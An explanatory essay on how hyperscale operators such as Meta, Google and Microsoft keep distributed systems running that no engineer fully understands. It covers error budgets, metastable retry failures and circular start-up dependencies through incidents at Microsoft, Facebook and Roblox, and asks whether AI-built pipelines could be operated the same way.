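# How hyperscale operators run distributed systems that no single engineer understands, and whether AI-built pipelines can be run the same way

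## What a hyperscale system is, and what nobody knows about it

A hyperscale operator is a company, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Cloudflare, that runs services on very large numbers of servers across many data centres. These companies run distributed systems, meaning software whose parts sit on many machines and work together over a network. The largest systems serve billions of people while thousands of engineers change them, and no engineer can fully predict how they will behave. Operators keep them working by monitoring them closely, limiting the damage any one change can do, rehearsing failures, and studying the failures that still happen.

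An AI-built pipeline is a chain of data preparation, training, testing and release for AI models, written and run largely by AI systems. The people responsible for one may not understand it, just as nobody understands a hyperscale system. If hyperscale operators can still run their systems safely, perhaps pipeline owners can too, with the same practices. "Nobody understands it" has a fairly specific meaning for hyperscale systems, and how far the comparison holds depends on that meaning.

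### One request through a large service

*Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (Tang, 2025) describes what happens when somebody opens facebook.com. The browser looks up the site's address, and Meta's address servers reply with that of a small data centre near the user, one of hundreds around the world. If the user wants a picture that this data centre already holds, it sends the picture directly. A newsfeed has to be newly generated, so the data centre forwards the request over Meta's private network to a region, which is a group of data centres within a few miles of one another, with up to a million servers in total. Companies that rent out computing usually divide a region into zones with separate power and networking, so that a customer's service can run in several zones and survive the loss of one. Meta plans around a smaller unit, the 10,000 to 20,000 servers that share one main electrical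 switchboard.

Inside the region, a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers, passes this one to a server running front-end code. The front-end code calls other programs to get what it needs, such as stored posts or a machine-learning model's choice of what to show. Most of these programs are microservices, separate pieces of software that each do one job for the business and offer other software a fixed set of calls. Microservices call other microservices, and the responses return back up the chain.

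Any of these calls may go unanswered because a machine has failed or is overloaded. The calling program therefore has a timeout, a limit on how long it waits, after which it may retry, or send the call again. Retries hide brief faults from the user, but they also add work to a system that may already be short of capacity.

Everything described so far belongs to the data plane, the part of the system that serves users' requests. The control plane configures, places and repairs the machines that serve those requests. In Meta's routing system, for instance, control-plane programs measure network delays, work out which region should answer which calls, and write the results to a shared database. Millions of routers in the data plane, which together carry billions of calls a second, configure themselves from copies of that database.

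Engineers change a hyperscale system in two main ways. A deployment puts new code on the servers. A configuration change alters settings that running code reads, such as how much traffic goes where or which users see a new feature. Meta can push a new configuration to millions of running processes within seconds, without restarting them.

### Scale and rate of change

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) measures Meta's whole system of services using the company's own records. On 21 December 2022 Meta had 18,500 active services, running as more than 12 million instances, or copies. About 60% of the service names came from a platform that gives each machine-learning model it hosts its own service name. Excluding that platform and one scheduler for training jobs leaves 7,400 services and 11.2 million instances. Engineers had written the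 services in sixteen programming languages. The number of links between services is less certain, because the paper gives it as over 180,000 in the summary and 393,622 in the detailed analysis. Nobody plans the overall structure, since each team controls how it builds and maintains its own services.

The number of instances almost doubled in 22 months, mainly because teams added new services. Roughly 180,000 new service names appeared in that time and about nine in ten disappeared, though short-lived machine-learning models account for much of the turnover. Of the ordinary services, 40% lasted the whole period and 7.7% were gone within a week.

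Huye and colleagues also examined 6.5 million traces, which are records of the path that a single request takes. For work behind the notifications tab, the median trace contained 498 service executions across 13 services, and the largest contained more than 80,000 executions. Where a request entered the system did not predict the size or shape of what followed. Individual services were more predictable. Depending on the workload, 72% to 82% of the services that called others made the same set of calls in more than half of their runs. An engineer who knows one service can therefore often predict what it will call next, but still have little idea what the whole request will do. Many traces ended early because of recording limits or missing instrumentation, so some requests were larger than these figures suggest.

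Tang's later figures are mostly about how fast Meta's systems change. Meta makes more than 100,000 live configuration changes a day. It deploys 97% of its services automatically, 55% whenever a code change passes its tests and 42% on a fixed schedule. More than 10,000 developers edit the front-end code, and a new version goes out every three hours, so an engineer's knowledge of it can be out of date within hours.

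Outside Meta, the public measurements are harder to use. In a Tufts DOCC Lab project, Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) examined call records released by the Chinese company Alibaba and found that many were internally inconsistent. Discarding the inconsistent ones left 58% of the traces from 2021. A repair method raised that to 84%, still leaving about one request in six without a reliable record of where it went.

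### Targets and error budgets

With so many parts, something is always failing. When the failure is bad enough, an automatic alert summons the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. At Google and many other companies this work belongs to site reliability engineering, which treats the running of a service as an engineering problem with a measurable target. The target is called a service-level objective. A Google speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* describes it as the baseline for an error budget, the amount of failure that the target leaves room for:

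error budget = (1 − target) × period

A service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for 52.56 minutes in a 365-day year. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs all over the world is nearly always working for somebody. Under the same target, a service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day may fail 250 of them.

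Google budgets for failure because perfect reliability would cost too much and users would not notice it. An improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. For a service that earns $1 million, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. Users' own internet providers already lose between 0.01% and 1% of requests. The budget also resolves a conflict between developers and reliability engineers, since Google judges developers by how fast they release and reliability engineers by how little breaks. Releases continue while some of the budget remains, and once it is gone, the team slows down and works on reliability.

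Downtime is the number of incidents multiplied by the time it takes to detect and recover from each one. In Google's example, three complete outages of 20 minutes each add up to 60 minutes, which misses a 99.99% target even if the service is perfect for the rest of the year. A service that cannot work without five others, each 99.999% available and failing at separate times, can also lose 26 minutes a year to them, half the downtime that a 99.99% target allows.

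Understanding the system affects this sum only through its effect on the other terms. An operator who halves the time to detect and recover gains as much as one who halves the number of incidents, and may do it without learning why the incidents occur. This is a large part of how companies meet strict targets with systems they cannot predict. The approach works only when somebody can recognise and reverse the harm. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The two faults might produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider taking the whole service down for the second.

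### Four abilities

"Understanding" a system covers at least four abilities, and people can have some of them without the others:

- explaining a part: saying how one service or machine works;
- predicting how parts interact: saying in advance what they will do together, including in conditions they have not met before;
- noticing harm: seeing quickly that users are getting errors, delays or wrong results;
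- restoring service: ending the harm, whether or not anybody knows the cause.

No single engineer understands a hyperscale system, in the sense that nobody can explain every part and nobody, even with colleagues' help, can reliably predict every interaction. Each part may still have someone who knows it well, and operators may be good at noticing harm and restoring service.

*Winter storm STELLA*, SNAFUcatchers' report of a 2017 workshop, describes three cases in which people had some of these abilities but not others. At the workshop, engineers from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX reviewed recent incidents with researchers from Ohio State University, led by David Woods. In one case, a team wanted a single new test server, and somebody changed an installation recipe to fetch the newest version of Apache, the program that answers web requests. An automatic updater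 picked up the recipe and began installing that version on several hundred live servers, where it failed to start. The team had believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. It noticed the trouble quickly, and restarting Apache worked, although the clean-up took hours. The site stayed up in the meantime partly because the updater was broken on a few servers, which kept the old version.

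In another case, a company's shared system for building and testing software stalled. The team deleted stale machines, killed worker processes and restarted things, but this helped only temporarily. It then learned that the supplier hosting its message queue had had a capacity problem in the same data centre. The supplier said the queue was not at fault. The team moved the queue anyway and the service recovered, but the supplier never told the team what had gone wrong.

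The remaining case shows that engineers sometimes need an explanation before they can restore service, and that the explanation can come late. Simple commands on a server took minutes because a program that recorded every command was trying to write to a jammed logging system. Switching to a backup server helped only until the backup slowed down too. The engineers restored service after they traced the jam to a log-processing program further along and killed it. The companies chose all three cases themselves, and all three ended well, so the cases show that engineers can repair failures they didn't predict, but not how often they succeed.

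SNAFUcatchers trace the surprises to the way engineers know their systems. Nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see screens, type commands, and infer the rest from a mental model. That model is always incomplete, usually wrong somewhere, and goes out of date as the system changes. The report uses the name Woods' Theorem for the idea that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it becomes less accurate. No proof or measurement supports this, but it fits the cases, in each of which experts discovered dependencies they had not known about. According to one remark in the report, engineers' skill lies in "being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". Knowledge of how the parts fit together is also hard to carry from one job to the next. Hochstein argues in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that this expertise depends on the messy details of a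 particular system, and that the software industry has never treated building it up as work in its own right.

Much of this thinking comes from medicine. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short 1998 treatise by the physician Richard Cook, sets out eighteen propositions about hazardous systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation. Cook argues that every such system contains latent faults, which do no harm until particular conditions coincide. The mix changes constantly as people repair some faults and introduce others, and a disaster requires several to combine. The system therefore always runs partly broken, and keeps going because it has spare capacity and because people make it work. In his view, safety is a property of the whole system, so checking the parts one by one cannot establish it. A new technology that removes small, frequent failures can also make rare, large ones possible,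 and this is hard to foresee.

Cook's treatise offers no data, but software engineers value it because they recognize their own experience in it. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a commentary by a web operator, calls it required reading for the industry. The workshop cases match it closely, since the weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before a minor event set them off. SNAFUcatchers also agree with Cook that people create safety continuously. They estimate that without engineers' constant effort, many internet platforms would stop within days, most within weeks and all within a year. They give no measurements, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a hyperscale system includes its engineers, and its reliability is weak evidence of what the software would do without them.

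### Spread knowledge and absent knowledge

When no single person understands a system, the knowledge may be spread across many people and documents, or nobody may have it at all. A rough test is whether asking the right people beforehand would have produced the answer.

Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), an essay by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, borrows an example of spread knowledge from the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli. In 1994 Bucciarelli asked whether anyone knows how their telephone works, if that includes call routing, echo suppression, satellites, repair crews and company finance. Different people know each of these things, and nobody knows them all. A reader's comment under the essay gives a first-hand example. In 1977 a team building a digital telephone switch kept running into a century of special cases in analogue signalling,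 so the programmers asked a veteran engineer called George, who thought for a while or looked in a binder and told them what happened next. Knowledge is spread in a similar way at Meta, on a larger scale. Tang's overview summarises the work of thousands of engineers, and Tang had no direct part in many of the systems it describes.

SNAFUcatchers' term for absent knowledge is "dark debt", meaning weaknesses in the interactions between distant parts that nobody can recognise until an incident exposes them. They concede that critics will say better design, code review and testing would catch these weaknesses, and answer that the companies with the outages had already used all of those methods. That shows that the usual methods miss some weaknesses, but not that no method could have found them. In the Apache case, somebody who knew the recipe's default settings might well have given a warning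 if asked. The connection looks obvious after an incident, which makes it hard to say whether the knowledge had been spread or absent. The distinction is also unclear in old software when the people who understood it have left and their successors have to work it out again from the code.

Operators need different remedies for knowledge that is spread across many people and knowledge that nobody has. An operator can gather spread knowledge if it knows whom to call, keeps those people on a rota, and gives them time to catch up with what has already happened. Calling more experts does not help with an interaction that none of them has ever seen. The operator then has to learn from the running system, and should keep any failures it learns from small.

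Simon Wardley, a writer on technology strategy, applies the distinction to AI in a comment on Surfing Complexity. He argues that an executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people who do, and that someone in that chain understands the code or can recover that understanding. When a language model writes the code and nobody studies it, the chain has no such person. Hochstein grants that AI will make matters worse but sees partial knowledge as the long-standing condition of complex technology. Hochstein has the stronger case about interactions, since engineers could not reliably predict those before AI either. Wardley's worry is about the parts. A hyperscale operator can usually find someone who can explain a given service, but there may be no such person for code that nobody has studied. Wardley probably overstates the loss in calling the understanding gone, because engineers can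 still read generated code if they are given the time, much as they read old software whose authors have left.

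## Metastable failures: overload that continues after its cause has gone

Some of the longest outages at large cloud companies come from interactions between parts that are each working as designed. In a metastable failure, an event causes a collapse in goodput, the rate at which a system completes useful work, and a feedback loop keeps goodput low after the event has ended. Every server may be running again, and users may be sending no more requests than usual, yet almost no requests succeed. Bronson and others described this class of failure at the HotOS workshop in 2021, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

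Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, set out the three states that Bronson and others distinguish:

- stable: the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from a temporary overload;
- vulnerable: the load is higher, and the system handles it as long as nothing goes wrong;
- metastable: the system is overloaded, does very little useful work, and stays that way.

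A trigger is an event that temporarily overloads a vulnerable system by adding work or removing capacity. The overload starts a sustaining loop, in which the system's response creates more work or reduces capacity further. That response is often something that normally helps, such as retrying failed requests.

A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone, whereas ordinary overload ends when the extra work stops arriving. The same failure can also be cascading, which describes how it spreads rather than why it lasts. In a cascading failure, for example, the remaining servers may take over the work of a server that has stopped and then stop too. Engineers can test whether a failure is metastable by removing the trigger and seeing whether the system recovers unaided.

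### A worked example with retries

Suppose a database can process C = 300 queries a second. If a program that calls it gets no answer before a timeout, the program sends the query once more. Users generate 280 queries a second, so the database has a little spare capacity and hardly any queries need a retry.

Now the network in front of the database fails for a few seconds. Every query times out and every program sends its query again, so demand doubles to 560 a second. When the network returns, the database receives 560 queries a second but can process only 300. The queue grows until queries wait in it for longer than the timeout. By the time the database answers a query, the program that sent it has stopped waiting. Nearly every query therefore fails and produces a retry, which keeps demand at 560. The service stays down even though the network is working and users are making the same requests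 as before.

The same 280 queries a second can therefore go with a healthy system or a collapsed one, depending on what happened earlier. More generally, if users generate L queries a second and programs retry each failed query r times, demand in a full collapse is (1 + r) × L. The collapse sustains itself when that is more than C, so the vulnerable range is:

C / (1 + r) < L < C

With one retry this range runs from 150 to 300 queries a second, and with three retries it starts at 75. The database recovers only when the load falls below the range. Cutting the load from 280 to 200 does not help, since 200 queries and their retries still make 400. At 140 the total is at most 280, which the database can handle, so the queue empties, answers arrive in time, and the retries stop. Users can then go back to sending 280. To end the collapse, operators therefore have to turn away almost half of their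 users' queries for a while, even though a healthy database could serve all of them.

The formula describes the worst case, because it assumes that every attempt fails. If the database worked only on queries whose senders were still waiting, it would answer 300 a second while 280 new ones arrived, and would catch up by itself however many retries there were. Retries therefore keep the collapse going only if the database also wastes capacity on queries whose senders have stopped waiting, as it does when it takes queries strictly in order of arrival.

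An operator could avoid the problem by never going above 150 queries a second, but that would leave half the database's capacity unused. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, staying safe would leave even more unused. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can handle 300 requests a second sits behind a cache that answers 90% of them, so the two together can serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives up to ten times what it can handle. To be safe against that, the operator would have to serve no more than 300 requests a second and lose nearly all the benefit of the cache. Operators therefore choose to run in the vulnerable range, and according to Huang and colleagues, they make a best guess at how far into it to go.

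### How often metastable failures happen

Bronson and others said that the pattern was common but gave no data. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for it and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Spotify and Amazon Web Services (AWS). At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the decade before the study were metastable. Huang and colleagues reported that the failures lasted 1.5 to 73.5 hours, most commonly between four and ten, but their table includes one of about ten minutes.

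About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or release, or latent defects like those Cook described. Around 35% of the incidents involved a jump in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents. Engineers recovered from over 55% of them by shedding load (refusing or limiting requests).

These figures are better evidence of what metastable failures look like than of how often they happen. Companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents, and a couple of dozen cases out of hundreds of reports is not many. Several classifications were judgement calls because the reports left out necessary details. Huang and colleagues also used the need to shed load as one of the signs of a metastable failure in their search, so load shedding was, as expected, common among the cases they found. The AWS count is probably the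 most informative, since it has a clear denominator, and it suggests that these failures make up a substantial share of the worst outages.

Bronson and others had concentrated on loops that add work. Huang and colleagues also describe loops that remove capacity, including one at Twitter in which garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory, slowed the servers and kept them slow. They reproduced different types of failure in three test applications and found that whether a system collapses depends on how heavily loaded it is, how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. A brief interruption that did no harm last month is therefore weak evidence that a slightly longer one will be harmless today.

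Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, has objected that the idea is less novel than Bronson and others claimed. Huang and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the phenomenon is not new and that engineers already had many names for instances of it, such as "retry storm", "death spiral" and "persistent congestion". Bronson and others added the claim that these are the same thing. Even if that is only a relabelling, it is useful during an outage, because an engineer who recognises the pattern can start reducing the load instead of looking for a trigger that is no longer there.

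### Predicting the collapse

Engineers can look for metastable behaviour by sending artificial traffic to a test copy of a service, but a single test may take a day or more to set up and run. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) try to calculate whether a service is prone to such behaviour instead. Their work is part of a wider effort to understand these failures at hyperscale operators, which Isaacs and others outlined at the HotOS workshop in 2025.

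The main example is a server that can handle an average of ten requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, the load jumps to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later. Without retries, the queue would start to empty once the load fell, because a simple queue tends to fill only while it receives more work than it can handle. This may be why queueing theorists had paid little attention to metastability.

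Alvaro and colleagues model the system as a continuous-time Markov chain, which jumps between states at random moments, with the chance of each jump depending only on the present state. Each state is a pair (u, v), where u is the number of requests at the server and v is the number of failed requests waiting for a retry. New requests raise u and completed ones lower it. The longer the queue, the more likely a new request is to time out, which raises v as well. Retries then move requests from v back into u.

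For each state, the model gives the direction in which the system is most likely to move. A short queue tends to empty, and a long one tends to fill up. The paper puts the turning point at about 65, 75 or 100 requests in different passages. All three are plausible, because a queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, which is exactly the timeout.

The formal definition of metastability uses escape probabilities, the chances that a system leaves a given group of states. A metastable system has two or more groups of states in which it stays for a long time, and it rarely moves between them. Alvaro and colleagues prove that a full queue in their model always empties eventually. The model gives an expected recovery time, which rises steeply once the queue's length passes the turning point. It can also estimate the effect of a remedy. It predicts that limiting arrivals to eight a second will clear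 the queue quickly, and the simulation shows the same result.

The formula from the database example gives a much lower limit. With capacity for ten requests a second and three retries, it guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second. The simulated system probably recovers at higher loads because some queued requests still finish before the timeout, so not every attempt is wasted. An operator who relied on the formula would get the system to recover, but would turn away far more users than necessary.

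The model needs arrival rates, service rates, timeouts and retry rules before it can predict anything. It also needs simulation runs, because its predictions can be well off unless it is adjusted to fit them. In the main example, this adjustment changed the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. Alvaro and colleagues report that at one hyperscale operator, models of three or fewer servers were enough to reproduce many problems, and that finding and reproducing them took hours instead of weeks. But the method covers only retry storms, in systems where requests travel in one direction from server to server.

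Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom. They separate a metastable fault, which is a weakness in how parts fit together, from a metastable failure, which is the lasting bad behaviour that can result. They start by giving each component a potential function, a number that measures how far the component is from where it should be. For a server that can process s requests per step and has Q in its queue, the number is:

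f = max(0, Q − s)

A component's actions must never raise its own number, and in good conditions must reduce it to zero. A metastable fault exists when components form a loop in which each one's attempts to correct itself can raise the next one's number or stop it from falling. In the retry example, the program resends its unanswered queries, which lengthens the database's queue. The database works through that queue by answering old copies, which keeps the program's newer queries waiting.

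Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires a metastable fault. Whether a fault leads to a failure depends on scheduling, the order in which the parts do their work. In their test model, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but a larger one fills the queue with retries of requests that the server has already answered, and goodput collapses. Giving original requests priority over retries can remove the problem. Scheduling also mattered in the database calculation, where the collapse depended on answering stale queries first.

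They apply the method to the retry storm and two other cases. In one, from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. Under a model that covers only overload, this would not count as the same kind of failure. They used an internal review of the incident to design a new cluster manager, the program that keeps the right number of servers running, and proved that it would settle after a shock. In the other case, a cache failure, they could remove the loop altogether.

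Unlike the Markov model, this theory can in principle rule out metastable failure completely, by showing that no harmful loop exists. To use it, somebody has to list the relevant components, say what each is meant to achieve, and describe how each affects the others. Meta has thousands of services and no overall plan of how they fit together, so nobody could supply such a list for the whole system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step, and they test it on models of systems, not on production code. Both theories are therefore most useful where engineers already suspect a particular interaction. Neither helps much with a loop that nobody has thought to model, such as the one in the Microsoft outage of November 2026.

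### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Teams, SharePoint, Copilot and other services that depend on it also failed. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report. Many customers got their service back sooner. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) describes email returning to one organisation after nearly 18 hours, and network traffic measurements in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) also show almost 18 hours of disruption.

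*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's preliminary account of the fault, which had been in place since July. Microsoft had built an update specifically for its network gateways, the servers through which requests reach services such as Exchange Online. The update had a defect that made parts of a Windows process wait for one another to release a shared lock. Under enough load, the waiting used up the server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run most of its load tests on machines with fewer. The update passed those tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

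Three conditions then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026, final version of 20 November): planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% of the gateway servers and attributed it to an unrelated fault; the final version corrects the cause to planned maintenance. With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual, even before any traffic from Teams arrives. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. In Bronson and others' terms, the gateways had been vulnerable since July without anyone knowing.

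Under the combined load, some gateways stopped responding. The service automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which had the same defect and now had more work, so they stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive, according to the preliminary report. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each would have had about five times its normal share. Automatic rerouting is sensible when a few servers break for unrelated reasons, but here it spread the failure because the servers shared a defect.

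Restarting servers did not end the outage, because the built-up traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Infoblox adds that retries by client programs delayed the recovery. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, lists a failed containment system among the causes. The defect was already months old, so the usual ways of undoing a change could not remove it quickly. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the Windows code's earlier behaviour.

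Microsoft sent customers its first notice about 20 minutes after widespread disruption began, according to a summary of the final report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft eventually delivered all the queued business email and found no permanent losses, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired and went back to their senders.

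The outage was plainly a cascading failure, and it was probably metastable in part. Unlike in the database example, one of its causes, the defect, was present throughout. But the defect alone does not explain why restarted servers kept failing, because it had done no harm for months under ordinary traffic. The waiting traffic and the retries explain that better. Microsoft's figures do not show how many of the 24 hours each of these causes accounts for. It would help to know whether servers with the corrected code could have handled the backlog straight away. If they could not, the loop was keeping the outage going independently of the defect.

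### Remedies and their risks

Since retries sustain more than half of the known cases, many remedies limit them. A retry budget allows retries only up to a fixed share of normal requests. With a budget of 10%, the database that receives 280 queries a second would receive at most 308 during a collapse instead of 560, and its vulnerable range would shrink from 150–300 to roughly 273–300. Budgets help even more when services call each other in a chain. If three services in a row each try their call twice, the database at the end may receive eight copies of one request. With a 10% budget at each step, the average is at most 1.33 copies. However, a budget can also block useful retries during smaller faults. If one query in five fails because a single machine is broken, a 10% budget covers only half of the retries that would have hidden the fault, and users see the rest as errors.

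Backoff makes a client wait longer before each new retry, usually by doubling the delay. Adding a random amount to the delay stops thousands of clients that failed together from retrying at the same moment. In the test model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, switching to backoff eliminates the failure, because clients there retry indefinitely and longer gaps mean fewer retries per second. Backoff is less effective when each query gets a fixed number of retries. In a long outage, 280 queries a second with one retry each still add up to 560 requests a second, however long the delay before each retry. Backoff also makes users wait, sometimes well after the service could have answered them.

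Giving original requests priority over retries avoids that delay, but the server has to be able to tell them apart. A user whose first attempt was lost may also wait behind people who arrived later.

Load shedding works whatever the source of the extra demand. The server refuses some requests on arrival so that it can finish the rest in time. This is the most direct way to bring the load below the point where the system recovers, but it deliberately harms some users to restore service for everyone. Refusing a request also takes a little work, and a client that treats the refusal as a fault may simply retry. If an overloaded server drops the health checks that a load balancer uses to find working machines, the load balancer may mark it as dead and send its traffic to other servers. Traffic was redirected in the same way from Microsoft's gateways, though those had actually stopped responding.

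A circuit breaker puts the limit in the calling program. After a set number of failures, the program stops calling the failing service, waits, and then sends a few trial requests before it resumes. This gives the service time to clear its queue. But databases often spread their data over many machines, and a breaker that treats the database as a single service may cut off all of it because one machine has failed. Users whose data is on healthy machines then lose access too.

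## Hidden and circular dependencies, and rehearsing recovery

Load shedding and circuit breakers help only when there are working servers behind them. After a large failure, engineers may have to start a whole data centre from nothing, and many of its systems cannot start without others that are also down. In a dependency graph of these systems, an arrow from A to B means that A needs B.

One system can need another to run, to start, or to be repaired. An online shop needs its database to run, because every page shows data from it. The shop may need a settings server only to start, if it reads the settings once and keeps them in memory. Engineers may need a login system and a deployment tool to repair the shop, though the shop itself never calls either. Traces of live requests show what a service needs to run, but they miss most of what engineers need to start or repair it, because a healthy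 service seldom uses those systems.

### A loop that stays invisible

A circular dependency is a loop in the graph. Suppose a company has a naming service, which programs use to look up each other's network addresses. To start, the naming service needs network settings from a configuration system, the configuration system needs a credential from the login system, and the login system needs the naming service to find its user database. Once running, each system keeps what it fetched and can continue without the others.

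Engineers can restart any one or two of these systems as long as at least one is still running. If only the naming service is up, for example, the login system can start, and then the configuration system can. Engineers are stuck only when all three are down, so a test that stops one or two will never find the loop, and the company may first learn of it when a power cut stops everything. As in a metastable failure, the systems then stay down after the power returns, but here the reason is that none of them can start.

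Engineers can start a set of systems from nothing if their start-up dependencies contain no loops, because each system can then be started after the ones it needs. Nobody could check for loops by eye at Meta, where Huye and colleagues counted at least 180,000 links between services, even counting only the calls that running services make.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 involved a circular dependency between a network and the tools for repairing it. The company, now Meta, published an account the next day, and Chapman (2021), in *FB Outage AAR I*, quotes the central passages.

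During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins Facebook's data centres. The command instead took down every backbone connection. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the bug would have been to find.

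The failure then spread to DNS, the internet's address book. Facebook's DNS servers announce routes, which tell other networks how to reach them, and withdraw those routes if they lose contact with the data centres. This normally sends users to another site when one site loses contact, but on 4 October every site lost contact at once. The servers all withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked. According to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), the network company Cloudflare saw a burst of route changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by 15:58 Facebook had stopped announcing the routes to its DNS servers.

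Engineers could not repair the backbone from their desks because the normal network and the out-of-band network, a separate one meant for emergencies, were both down. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) confirms that the outage also broke internal tools that engineers use every day. Others on Chapman's mailing list guessed that the emergency network itself relied on DNS, which would explain its failure, but Meta's account does not give the reason.

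Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres. The buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, so these security measures delayed the repair. The outage lasted about six hours. Once the backbone was working again, engineers still could not switch everything on at once, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of load could have overloaded electrical equipment and caches. They restored the load gradually, drawing on their experience of disaster drills, although none of those drills had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

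### Roblox, 28 to 31 October 2021

Later that month the gaming platform Roblox was down for 73 hours. Roblox (2022) traces the failure to Consul, a program its services used to find one another. The programs that placed work on servers and handed out credentials also depended on Consul, as did critical parts of the monitoring. When Consul slowed down, engineers lost measurements that would have helped them find out why.

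Over two days they suspected a failing machine, heavy traffic, a rush of reconnecting services, and the more powerful servers they had installed as a remedy. About 50 hours after the first signs of trouble, they switched off a recently added Consul feature, and the typical time to write a record fell from 2 seconds to 0.3 seconds. Roblox does not estimate how many of those hours were due to the missing telemetry. The two underlying software faults were obscure, so the diagnosis might have been slow even with the telemetry.

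Getting players back took another day. Roblox had built its cache deployment tool to adjust a running system, and it worked poorly for starting a large one from scratch. Engineers then admitted players in steps of roughly 10% to avoid overloading the empty caches. Roblox has since made its telemetry independent of the systems it monitors.

### Ways to break a loop

A loop stops being dangerous if one system in it can start without the next. In the naming example, the naming service could keep a copy of its network settings on disk. This is a simple case of static stability, which means that a system continues on its last known state when its control plane is down. The saved state gets older all the time, so the system may send requests to machines that no longer exist. It also cannot count on the control plane to add servers during a failure, so the operator has to pay for them beforehand.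 A service that has to survive the loss of one of n equal zones without adding servers needs a total capacity of:

n / (n − 1) × peak load

With three zones this is 1.5 times the peak load, and with two zones it is twice the peak.

Static stability may also run out before engineers have repaired the control plane. In December 2020, according to Google Cloud (2020), a change to file permissions stopped the network's control plane in one London zone from choosing a leader, the machine that gives out configuration. Tests had missed the problem because the test environments no longer contained some permissions that the live zone still used. Google had designed the network to "fail static", and it ran normally for several minutes. Then the zone's routes disappeared, and the outside world could not reach the zone for 84 minutes. Engineers needed about an hour to begin reversing the change, far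 longer than the network stayed stable. Meanwhile, the control plane could not move customers' virtual machines off broken hardware, even where those virtual machines could still run.

Layering rules prevent circular dependencies by assigning each system a level and allowing it to depend only on systems at lower levels. Engineers can then start systems safely from the lowest level up. Teams at the lowest levels cannot use the company's convenient shared tools, so they have to maintain simpler substitutes. The rules need constant enforcement, since one exception can create a loop.

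Emergency access, which may include a separate network, spare credentials and written instructions, lets engineers in when the normal tools are down. After a Google Cloud outage, GitLab's *Incident Review* recommended keeping escalation procedures and contact details offline. But access that bypasses the normal login is also useful to attackers, and it may not work in an emergency if nobody tests it regularly. Facebook's emergency network failed along with everything else. Meta still defended the strict physical security at its data centres, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare disaster.

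Engineers can also search for dependencies automatically. They can start a service in a test environment containing only the systems its team has listed, and if it fails to start, the list is missing a dependency. Meta runs start-up tests, called Belljar, whenever engineers change the control plane of Twine, the system that places programs on its servers. According to Meta's *lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026), the tests remove most, if not all, dependency risks before deployment. Meta also keeps a recovery kit that can start Twine when Twine's own services are down. It has to maintain both the tests and the kit because the tests may miss a dependency.

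Some hidden dependencies are not circular. When flooding took Google's Paris region offline in April 2023, parts of the company's management console failed worldwide because they queried every region. Google fixed them by removing Paris from the list of regions to query (Google Cloud, 2023).

### Rehearsing disasters

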